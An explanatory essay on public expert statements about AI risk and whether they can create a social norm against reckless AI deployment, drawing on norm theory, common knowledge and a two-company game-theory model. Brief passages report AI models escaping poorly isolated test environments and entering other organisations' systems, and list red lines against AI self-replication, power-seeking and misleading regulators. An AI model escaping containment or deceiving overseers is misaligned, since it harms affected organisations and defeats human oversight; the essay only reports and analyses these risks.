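# Expert statements on AI risk and whether they create a social norm against reckless deployment

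## The expert statements, and what a social norm is

Since 2023, AI researchers and employees of AI companies have signed a series of public statements warning that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. An expert statement is a public document on AI risk signed by researchers, company staff or other recognised experts. Some contain only a warning, while others include a demand on companies or governments. Part of the hope behind them is that if everybody can see that the experts agree, deploying a dangerous system without proper care might become something no frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI systems of its time) would dare to do. That would be a social norm, and it would restrain companies even where no law did.

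How much the statements can contribute to such a norm depends first on what people have actually signed.

### The five main statements

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The signers called on all AI labs to stop at once, for at least six months, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, the model that OpenAI had released earlier that month. The count in Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* stands at 31,810 signatures. Elon Musk was the name that the Los Angeles Times, in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), picked out. Two leading researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, also backed the letter, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*

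Two months later, on 30 May 2023, another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), released the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It declared that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of academics and business leaders signed, and CAIS confirmed their signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs Top Academics*, led with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern neural networks, and with the heads of three frontier developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but Meta's did not. The statement is about what the world should worry about and commits its signatories to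 no action, so a chief executive could sign it and still approve a training run without contradiction.

The statement with the most detailed rules is also the least famous. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings between scientists from China and from Western countries, and the participants in one of them issued IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on 11 March 2024. They named five things that no AI system should do:

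- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

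To enforce the lines, the scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above a certain size, and to open their markets only to countries whose rules meet a shared standard. Developers would have to show convincingly that a system will not cross a line. The scientists also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The text's weight depends on who took part rather than how many people signed, because there was no open signature drive.

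On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, with a much broader coalition than before. The signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will keep the work safe and under control, and until the public firmly supports it. FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell alongside five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, the broadcaster Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and several actors. In the release, Russell insists that the proposal only requires adequate safety measures and is not a ban in the usual sense.

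Reported signature counts differ. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported more than 15,000 on the day of the launch, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter soon reported more than 50,000. In late July 2026 the statement's own site showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while a separate FLI list of letters showed 134,015. The higher number may be more recent, but 71,390 is safer to use. FLI checks every published signature by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review the entries. It labels people "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have publicly declared their support. The totals therefore count people with a working email address, most of whom are surely not AI experts.

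Employees of frontier developers wrote the fifth statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which appeared on 28 July 2026. They believe that their companies may be close to automating AI research itself, and they see "a real risk" that capabilities will then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools to slow development down if that ever became necessary.

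The list of signers opened at 1,134 names and had reached 1,386 by 19 September 2026. It includes Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from launch day, has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. This is the only statement for which somebody could estimate the share of staff who signed, because the signers all belong to a known group of companies. The researcher Andrew Trask divided the signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI, 1.9% for Google and DeepMind, and about 4% across the three. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced these figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employee counts are rough and include sales and office staff as well as researchers. Staff at xAI,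 Musk's company, were conspicuously missing.

People decline to sign for many reasons, so a 4% signing rate does not show that the other 96% disagree. But with so few signing, the signatures do not establish an expert consensus, which is wide agreement among the relevant experts on a stated claim. Only a survey or a review can establish that.

### How far the demands differ

| Statement | Addressed to | Demand | When it applies |
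|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI labs | Stop training systems beyond GPT-4 | Immediately, for six months or more |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nobody in particular | Treat the risk as a global priority | No date or condition |
| IDAIS red lines, March 2024 | Governments above all, then developers | Five prohibitions, with registration and proof of safety | Registration at once, tests before a system could cross a line |
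| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody in particular | Prohibit development | Until scientists agree that it is safe and the public wants it |
| Pacing statement, July 2026 | US government | Support work on tools for slowing down | If slowing down becomes necessary |

These statements should not be counted as one broad agreement, because a person can think that extinction is a serious risk and that a six-month pause is useless, and many evidently do. Who signs also depends on what a statement demands. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction sentence but not the pause letter, and no head of a frontier developer appears among the people whom FLI presented at the launch of the superintelligence statement. Amodei did sign *Pacing the Frontier*, which leaves the immediate work to governments. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of that text, according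 to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The leaders of the industry have so far signed statements that require little of them right away. They may sincerely believe that only joint action makes sense, but their signatures are still limited evidence of how they will act later.

Critics have also called the statements vague. When the superintelligence statement came out, the policy writer Dean Ball and others objected that the signers had given no details of how a moratorium would work, and that making one work would be very hard. According to the Center for AI Safety, the blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus is useful because it motivates people to develop the details. Both can be right, since a short text attracts more signatures but also leaves a company more room to argue that it has broken no rule. FLI described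 superintelligence in the statement as AI that outperforms all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but in the press release as AI that does so at "most" of them. A very capable but uneven system might fit the second description and not the first.

### New statements in the autumn of 2026

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter on AI systems that can conduct cyberattacks. It followed several incidents in which models had escaped poorly isolated test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that the signers want an international body to set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a register of serious security incidents, which would eventually be public. They want developers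 to keep frontier models air-gapped at first, meaning physically cut off from outside networks, and they consider voluntary commitments insufficient. Six companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, with no formal mechanism to enforce it. Of all the statements, this letter comes closest to giving an instruction that an engineer could follow or break.

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is among the texts from the same season that closely resemble the expert statement. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is a declaration in which governments, companies and civil-society groups commit, among other things, to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the leaders of six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI,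 Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Because the companies themselves are parties, the text is closer to a mutual promise than anything their employees have signed. However, Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks means of enforcement.

Team Human's *#TeamHuman* is a campaign by popular video makers, who call for "a global slowdown through international agreements" and invoke "a chorus of experts" in support. CAIS is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The campaign is one way that people who will never read an expert statement can learn that experts agree. According to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, on 30 November Amodei published an essay asking that government be able to halt development temporarily, and Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued in another for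 limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The essays give the views of three influential executives, and nobody else signed them.

### What a social norm is

The most useful account of social norms for this question comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006). It defines a social norm as a rule for a certain kind of situation that people prefer to follow as long as they hold two beliefs. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough others in the group follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough others in the group think people ought to follow it, and may be ready to punish those who don't. Someone who loses either belief may stop complying.

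A queue at a bus stop has all the parts of a social norm. Most people in it would rather get on first, but they wait because they see others waiting and expect angry looks if they push in. If the bus is late and half the crowd rushes the door, somebody who still thinks queueing is right will probably rush too, to avoid being left behind. The queueing stops because the empirical expectation has gone, even though nobody's moral opinion has changed. If people keep lining up but nobody minds a queue-jumper, the line is only a habit, and the first person in a hurry will ignore it.

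The bus stop example also shows how a norm differs from a law, a shared opinion and a company policy. If the town passes a by-law against pushing in, that is a law, because officials can fine an offender whatever the other passengers expect. If every passenger privately dislikes pushing in but doesn't know what the others think, there is a shared opinion but no norm. If one passenger resolves always to wait, that resembles a company policy, which one party sets for itself and can drop by itself. An AI company's promise to test its models before release is a policy of this kind until other companies do the same, expect it of one another and object when one of them fails to.

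The mathematician Baronchelli (2024), in *Shaping new norms for AI*, uses the word "norm" more loosely, to cover both regulations and conventions. In this account, formal institutions such as governments can impose norms, while informal ones such as religious leaders or universities can propose them but can't make everyone obey. Norms can also emerge as countless people adjust to one another, as with shaking hands. The expert statements fit the informal route because the experts have standing but little power to enforce a rule. Baronchelli also warns that AI changes much faster than norms usually form.

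Bicchieri's account raises the question of whose expectations count, which the signature totals don't show. A norm exists within a group whose members watch one another. For a norm among frontier developers, that group is small, perhaps a dozen companies with their executives and senior researchers. The 71,390 people who signed the superintelligence statement are mostly outside it, and Anthropic cannot infer from their signatures what OpenAI will do next month. The signers can still matter as voters, customers or future employees whom a company would rather not anger.

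### Common knowledge

Publishing a list of names can create common knowledge, which private conversations cannot do. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. At a bus stop, for example, each passenger can see the line and can see that the others see it too. A norm requires something close to common knowledge, because people's willingness to comply depends on what they think others believe.

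A 2026 dispute over military uses of AI shows the mechanism. Anthropic had rejected terms from the US Department of War, and its rivals were reportedly negotiating to accept them. Employees of Google and OpenAI then wrote a joint open letter, quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They argued that the officials were exploiting each company's fear that its rival would yield, and that this tactic fails once employees at each company know the others' position. They wrote the letter to create "shared understanding and solidarity".

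The same idea appears in the statements on catastrophic risk. CAIS introduced its sentence as a way to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take the most severe risks seriously, and FLI used the same phrase about people who oppose a rush to superintelligence. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented under *Pacing the Frontier* that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

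In each case, though, the common knowledge concerns what people fear or think desirable. That affects the normative expectation but leaves the empirical one unchanged, or even weakens it. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* say that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A reader at a rival firm learns that many colleagues elsewhere would like to go slower but do not expect their employers to do so.

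### Why people disagree about "reckless"

Reckless deployment means putting an AI system into use, inside or outside the company that built it, without the precautions that experts or the company have said its risks require. The definition includes use inside the company, called internal deployment, because a model there can write code, run experiments and reach the internet for months before the public hears of it.

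The word "reckless" appears in none of the four later statements, and most of the five are about something other than deployment. The pause letter is about training, and the superintelligence and pacing statements are about development. Only the IDAIS scientists deal directly with systems in use. A norm against reckless deployment therefore has to extend what the signers agreed to, and people extend it in different ways. FLI's campaign material, *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, invites supporters to demand a ban on "the reckless development of superintelligence". In that usage, developing superintelligence at all under present conditions is reckless.

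The scientists behind the October 2026 letter made a narrower criticism, of poor security. According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, they called some of the recent break-ins "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", which better isolation could have prevented. A norm against sloppy containment might win support from people who would never endorse a ban on superintelligence. But it would prevent less harm if the worst dangers come from systems that engineers fail to control even when they competently follow today's containment standards.

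Measuring a company against its own promises avoids part of the dispute, because people can agree that a developer skipped a test it had announced without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. But this standard can't be applied to a company that has made no promises. A developer accused of moving too fast can also answer that waiting would let a more careless developer get ahead.

### The chain from agreement to restraint

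For the statements to restrain a developer in the way their supporters hope, six things have to happen:

1. The relevant experts agree on a definite claim about the risk, or about what precautions it requires.
2. Someone publicises the agreement, so that it becomes common knowledge and does not stay a finding in a survey report.
3. People believe it, above all the people whose approval, labour, money or votes a developer needs.
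4. Each developer expects the other developers to comply.
5. Somebody outside the team responsible sees violations when they occur, including violations in internal deployment.
6. Violators pay. They face a sanction, meaning any cost that others impose on them, from criticism and the loss of staff to legal penalties.

The first three conditions help create the normative expectation. The fourth is the empirical expectation itself, which signatures alone do the least to establish. Detection and sanctions then give a company that does not share the experts' worry a reason to act as if it did.

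The conditions are not all equally important. Strong enough penalties could restrain a company whose leaders think the experts are wrong, and a few developers who trusted one another could hold back without any public campaign. Expectation and punishment also reinforce each other. A company has little reason to expect restraint from rivals who would face no penalty for breaking the rule, and few people bother to punish conduct they consider normal in the industry. A norm may therefore fail to start even if every company in the group would welcome it.

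## Whether statements can restrain companies that compete: two views

People who worry about advanced AI disagree about whether publicity can start a norm against reckless deployment. Some think that companies race largely because each assumes the others will, and that visible agreement can break that assumption. Others think that a company that holds back loses ground regardless of what its rivals' staff have signed. John Schulman and Leo Gao put the two cases most plainly in their comments on *Pacing the Frontier*, which they both signed.

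### The case that visible agreement can restrain developers

Some advocates of restraint think AI developers could coordinate the way drivers do at traffic lights. Most drivers stop at a red light even when no police officer is near, largely because they trust other drivers to do the same. If the head of every frontier developer understood that a system nobody can control would ruin its builder along with everyone else, and knew that the other heads understood this too, none of them would gain anything by finishing first. On this account, the race continues because people believe somebody will build the system anyway. That belief is partly self-fulfilling, since people who think the system is inevitable see no point in holding back.

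Advocates of this argument admit that it has limits. Common knowledge about a controversial claim is hard to create, and plenty of governments and companies know the facts about the climate but carry on as before. The knowledge also has to reach everyone who can build a dangerous system, because one exception is enough to cause harm. The advocates would therefore combine publicity with rules that keep the number of people able to build such systems small, for example by tracking the specialised chips that AI training needs.

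Schulman applies similar reasoning to the companies. He values the common knowledge that the July statement creates, and he wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that he would like labs to "start designing these mechanisms voluntarily" before the US government gets involved. A list of names could help a little with that, because a research chief who wants to propose a joint testing rule can see which of her counterparts at other labs might be willing to talk. Mowshowitz called the letter the most important in years and also valued it as evidence that support for such a request inside the labs was stronger than he and others had thought. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies. The Statement on Superintelligence also aims to create common knowledge, but mostly among people outside the industry.

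In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asks what makes coordination so hard for the people in charge, naming Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who have all said that AI poses a huge risk. "I don't feel like they are bringing their A game to this," she concludes. She notes that they are rich, clever and used to getting their way, and that one is a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. If they decided together to pause, she doubts that reluctant colleagues or the details of verification would stop them. They would also need the leader of China, who might refuse to talk to them, want AI however dangerous it is to his own country, or want nothing they can offer, but she thinks none of these is obviously true.

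Her post is short, consists mostly of questions, and gives no evidence that the four would keep an agreement once they had made it. But it does shift the burden of proof to people who say competition makes restraint impossible. They should be able to say who tried to arrange it and where the attempt failed.

Five months later the same four men partly tested her argument. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Altman promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, the first step of Amodei's plan. Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

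Agreement on a general direction took less than a day, but agreement on anything binding has taken much longer. Eleven weeks after the essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. In December, the signatories of the voluntary White House accord set themselves deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists an external auditor and an internal monitoring team by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. If the companies meet these deadlines, outsiders will have a better chance of noticing when one of them cuts corners.

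Competition law is an obstacle that Grace does not mention. On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's company, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint treats the public exchange of 12 September as the main act of coordination and the July employee statement as an early sign of it. The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down, but not to a company deciding to do so on its own. These are only allegations, but they put the signers in an awkward position, because the more a statement reassures rivals about one another, the more it resembles the agreement the plaintiffs call illegal.

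American officials have been less worried about safety collaboration than the plaintiffs, but they have not settled the matter. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former antitrust officials doubt that the labs need a special exemption, and that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division has invited the labs to bring him concrete concerns. The nearest model, a 2014 policy on sharing information about cyberattacks, covers technical warnings and defences but does not necessarily resolve whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Sharing a method for testing models is therefore less legally risky than jointly deciding to hold them back.

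In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also describes how restraint can spread without any agreement, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he writes, the other companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

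Amodei is an interested party, and he gives no figures for how often this happens. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism, but he notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may get a false impression of what recruits care about. He also thinks Anthropic drags its rivals into two races, one towards good practice and one towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes part of this, saying that the approach works best for the company in the lead and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

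### The case that competition defeats statements

Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that going slower would buy much-needed time "but no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Shivam, in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, explains that a company that slows down by choice may simply let its competitors move ahead, and that governments increasingly treat leadership in AI as a matter of national competitiveness. Gao still thinks signing has some use, since he ends his comment with a call to coordinate. He sees the statement as a request for help with a problem that the signers can't solve inside their own companies.

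Amodei also has some sympathy with this view. In September, he warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he preferred regulation because it reaches "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that by the end of November he was arguing that voluntary commitments are too fragile, because one company backing out is enough to endanger the public.

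Anthropic's conduct gives a rough idea of how much restraint one company will risk alone. Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a more capable model to help build its successors. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. The short wait may be only a cautious first trial, but it is also what one would expect from a company that fears waiting alone. In February 2026, Anthropic had already dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards fell short.

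On the other hand, Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, at least six weeks, to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment (how closely it does what its developers intend). Some critics argue that the labs exist to build ever more powerful AI and that their structure prevents them from slowing down voluntarily, whatever their staff believe. The delay is evidence against that view, but not against Gao's claim, which was about stopping rather than slowing.

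### Why a signature may prove little

The other sceptical argument is that signing a statement takes little effort. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to outlaw superintelligent AI, answered Amodei's November essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Signing is about as easy for someone who will keep to the spirit of a statement as for someone who won't, so a rival who reads the list of signatories cannot tell the two apart.

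The July statement makes this worse, because its signers ask nobody to slow down now and do not spell out the worst dangers. Mowshowitz admires it as about the strongest statement that so many people would have signed. But because of these omissions, readers can infer little from a signature about what the signer would give up.

However, signing can be risky. Some of the anonymous July signers presumably expected trouble at work or elsewhere. A junior engineer who signs openly may be taking a bigger risk than a chief executive whose company has endorsed the text.

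Some critics think chief executives may even benefit from signing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The American Conservative argues that the proposals would create a cartel, because large established companies can bear burdens that new ones couldn't. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, makes a similar complaint about fixed costs. Even a leader with a selfish motive would have a good reason to keep its promise, because a freeze would preserve its lead. Its rivals would lose their chance to catch up, so they have less reason to join or comply.

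### An illustration with two companies

A small example with invented numbers shows what each side has to assume. Companies A and B each have a new model whose safety work is unfinished. Each can restrain itself and finish the work, or deploy the model at once. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | B restrains | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3 | 0 |
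| **A deploys** | 3 + g − pc | 1 |

Here g is the competitive gain from deploying alone, p is the chance that somebody detects the deployment, and c is the company's loss if they do. The expected penalty for deploying alone is therefore pc.

Suppose first that g is 1 and there is no penalty, so pc is 0. If B restrains, A gets 4 by deploying and 3 by restraining. If B deploys, A gets 1 by deploying and 0 by restraining. A does better by deploying in both cases. The same is true for B, so both deploy and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by restraining. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A statement that persuades A that B will restrain does not help, because A would still get 4 by deploying and only 3 by restraining.

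Now suppose that outsiders detect a lone deployer half the time and that it loses 3 when detected, so pc is 1.5. Deploying alone now brings A 2.5, less than the 3 it gets if both restrain, so A does better to restrain if B does. If B deploys, A still does better by deploying too, which brings 1 instead of 0. A's best choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

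Let q be the probability that A gives to B restraining. If A restrains, it can expect 3q. If it deploys, it can expect q(3 + g − pc) + (1 − q). Restraint is at least as good when

q ≥ 1 / (1 + pc − g),

which with these numbers is 1/1.5, or two thirds. If A thinks there is an even chance that B will restrain, it expects 1.5 from restraint and 1.75 from deploying, so it deploys. If an expert statement raises A's estimate to 70%, restraint brings 2.1 and deploying 2.05, and A holds back. Neither the technology nor the penalty has changed, and A has not become any more worried about AI.

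The stronger the penalty, the less confident A needs to be that B will restrain. When pc is 3, a one-third chance is enough, but when pc is 1.1, A must be about 91% sure. When pc is below g, the formula gives a probability above 1 or has no meaningful solution. No amount of confidence in B will then make A restrain, so a statement that only raises that confidence won't change A's decision.

Even when the penalty is large enough, A's signature should not reassure B very much. If A secretly intends to deploy, it still wants to reassure B by signing, because it gets 2.5 if B holds back and only 1 if B deploys too. B learns more from an action that a company with bad intentions would be reluctant to take, such as letting in an outside evaluator who can see what employees see.

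Trust is even harder with more companies. If a dozen developers are in the same position, and any one of them can spoil the benefits of restraint for the rest, each company depends on all eleven rivals to hold back. If it thinks each rival is 95% likely to do so, and that they decide independently, the chance that all of them will is about 57%, which is less than the two thirds it needs. This is roughly Amodei's worry about the one company that backs out, and it explains why the near-absence of xAI staff from the July list matters more than their share of the industry's workforce would suggest.

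The example also assumes that only a company that deploys alone faces a penalty. That is reasonable when the penalty is criticism from peers, who seldom condemn what they are doing themselves. But a law can fine every company that deploys. If both companies face an expected penalty of 1.5 whenever they deploy, A gets −0.5 by deploying alongside B and 0 by restraining itself, so A restrains itself whether or not it trusts B to do the same. In Ya Libnan, Amodei makes the same point: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

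Believers in common knowledge have a good answer, which is that the payoffs leave out the danger. Suppose that a deployment by either company or by both brings an expected loss of d to each of them, because a disaster would also harm a company that had been careful. The condition for restraint becomes q ≥ 1 / (1 + pc + d − g). With no penalty and a d of 1.5, A again needs to be two thirds sure of B. Fear of the disaster deters deployment as a penalty would, without anyone having to detect anything. An expert statement could therefore matter even without enforcement, if it changes what executives believe about the danger of their own products.

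That is harder than convincing them that AI in general is dangerous. Amodei writes that it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. An executive can sincerely fear the technology, think their own company's precautions are good enough, and regard the rival's model as the real threat. For that executive, d is small, and getting ahead of the rival looks responsible.

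### Whether to condemn the people who build AGI

Some people want companies to be penalized through moral disgust, which does not require government action. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that public hostility could cut off resources needed to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), even while companies and countries race each other. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

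Miller thinks stigma would most threaten AI companies' supply of talent, because AI researchers are used to admiration, have little practice at being hated, and could find well-paid work in computer games or cybersecurity. Investors might avoid AI as many already avoid tobacco and weapons, and stigma attached to a small AI laboratory could lower its parent company's share price. Suppliers of chips, cloud computing, legal advice and banking might withdraw to protect their own reputations. Restrictive laws would also become easier to pass. Miller thinks that public revulsion made it fairly easy to ban chemical weapons and human cloning, and that the laws against cannabis weakened as the stigma faded.

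He wrote this as a forecast and did not say in the essay whether a backlash would be good. Investors, at least, have shown few signs of a backlash so far. Outlook India reports that xAI raised $20 billion to expand its computing infrastructure, and the same article describes the xAI owner's support for pacing the frontier.

Those who do want a backlash argue that warnings without blame sound insincere, because a parent who believed a neighbour was endangering the children would do more than publish a technical assessment. They add that a decade of friendly conversation between safety advocates and AI developers has not slowed anything. Critics can't change the developers' salaries, they say, but can at least make the jobs less respectable.

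The main reply is that treating people as morally reprehensible is unproductive when they have broken no widely shared norm. There is a strong norm against hiding or downplaying a danger, but not against speeding up a technology that one believes will do good on balance, even if credible people think it could kill everyone. On this view, it might be fair to blame executives who have been less than frank about the risk, but there is no basis for blaming an ordinary engineer. The reply leaves open whether social penalties short of moral condemnation might work.

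Advocates of stigma answer that someone has to enforce every norm before it is popular. In their example, a trader who refuses to deal with liars in a town that tolerates lying will lose some business but may gain a circle of honest partners. The example is fair, but the trader has something to offer those partners, while someone who denounces AI researchers from outside may have nothing the researchers want. In Bicchieri's terms, a norm needs people to believe that enough of their own group disapproves of breaking it, and an engineer whose colleagues all find the denunciation absurd learns that they don't disapprove. Some of the people denounced also work on safety inside the labs, and outsiders may one day depend on them to report a violation.

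The advocates disagree about how far the blame should extend, and the two-company example suggests that this matters a good deal. If stigma falls equally on everyone who works at a frontier developer, it lowers all four payoffs by the same amount, so the comparison between restraining and deploying doesn't change. Such stigma might shrink the industry, which is what Miller had in mind, but it gives no company a reason to finish its safety tests. To provide that reason, stigma would have to fall harder on companies that skip the tests. People who regard all work on AGI as reckless will not see this as an objection, since they don't want a norm that careful developers could satisfy.

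### The facts on which the two views part

Much of the dispute is about how much a company gains by deploying while its competitors hold back. In an ordinary software market, a lead of a few weeks may be worth little, and a moderate penalty would outweigh it. If AI systems begin to automate AI research, the same lead could grow with each new model. The July signers expect this to happen, which implies that companies will be more tempted to deploy just when restraint is most needed. Statements that would restrain companies if AI advanced more slowly could then fail, unless the penalties also rose.

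The two sides also disagree about how likely and how severe the penalty for reckless deployment would be. Internal deployment is much easier to hide than a public release, and estimates of how often outsiders would notice it are disputed. It is equally unclear how much those who did notice could hurt the company. Amodei's story about recruits implies that companies fear for their reputation among engineers, but he also appeals to the law, which implies that this fear is not enough to restrain them.

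Whether statements can restrain companies also depends on what executives expect of one another, including those in China and those whose staff have signed nothing, and on how dangerous they privately think their own models are. Signatures are weak evidence of either. A delay to a training run is better evidence, because the company gives up time that its rivals can use.

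## Whether AI experts agree about the risk

Public statements can make expert agreement common knowledge only if experts do agree, and some prominent researchers deny that they do. Hinton and Bengio, who have signed several of the statements, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts LeCun, who considers the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI to be effectively zero, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates it at 99%. Signatures from two of the three prizewinners show that some eminent people are worried, but they don't show that their peers share the worry.

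### The sceptics' case

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, set out the sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial. Their argument depends on separating three things that people often confuse: new AI methods, the products companies build with them, and how people and organisations use those products. Methods can improve very fast while products and their use lag by decades. For example, factory owners got little out of electric power for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned whole factories around the production line.

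The lag is longest where mistakes have serious consequences. One company's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection. Because of failures like this, Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and regulators to accept AI slowly, and people to stay in control of it. They find the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They also think drastic measures against it would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

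Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about adoption, so higher test scores since they wrote do not refute it. The argument is weaker against harms that need no adoption. In 2026, for example, a model escaped a badly isolated test environment and entered the computers of another organisation, which had not chosen to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that they are describing the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. Somebody could accept nearly all of their essay and still think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe. The disagreement would then be about what a 5% chance justifies.

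The sceptics' other objection is that signatures count only the people who agree, and leave no record of those who read a statement and rejected it. A public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI gives an idea of how much this self-selection can matter. Before the event began, the audience put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2%. Some of the gap has other causes, because the Harvard question assumed that development continues unimpeded, and AI had advanced considerably since 2023. But people who attend an event about a danger are also likely to be more worried about it than those who don't.

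The non-profit Palisade Research ran into the same difficulty when it filmed interviews with current and former staff of frontier developers. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade calls its sample selective. Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are overrepresented among the twelve whose interviews it has published.

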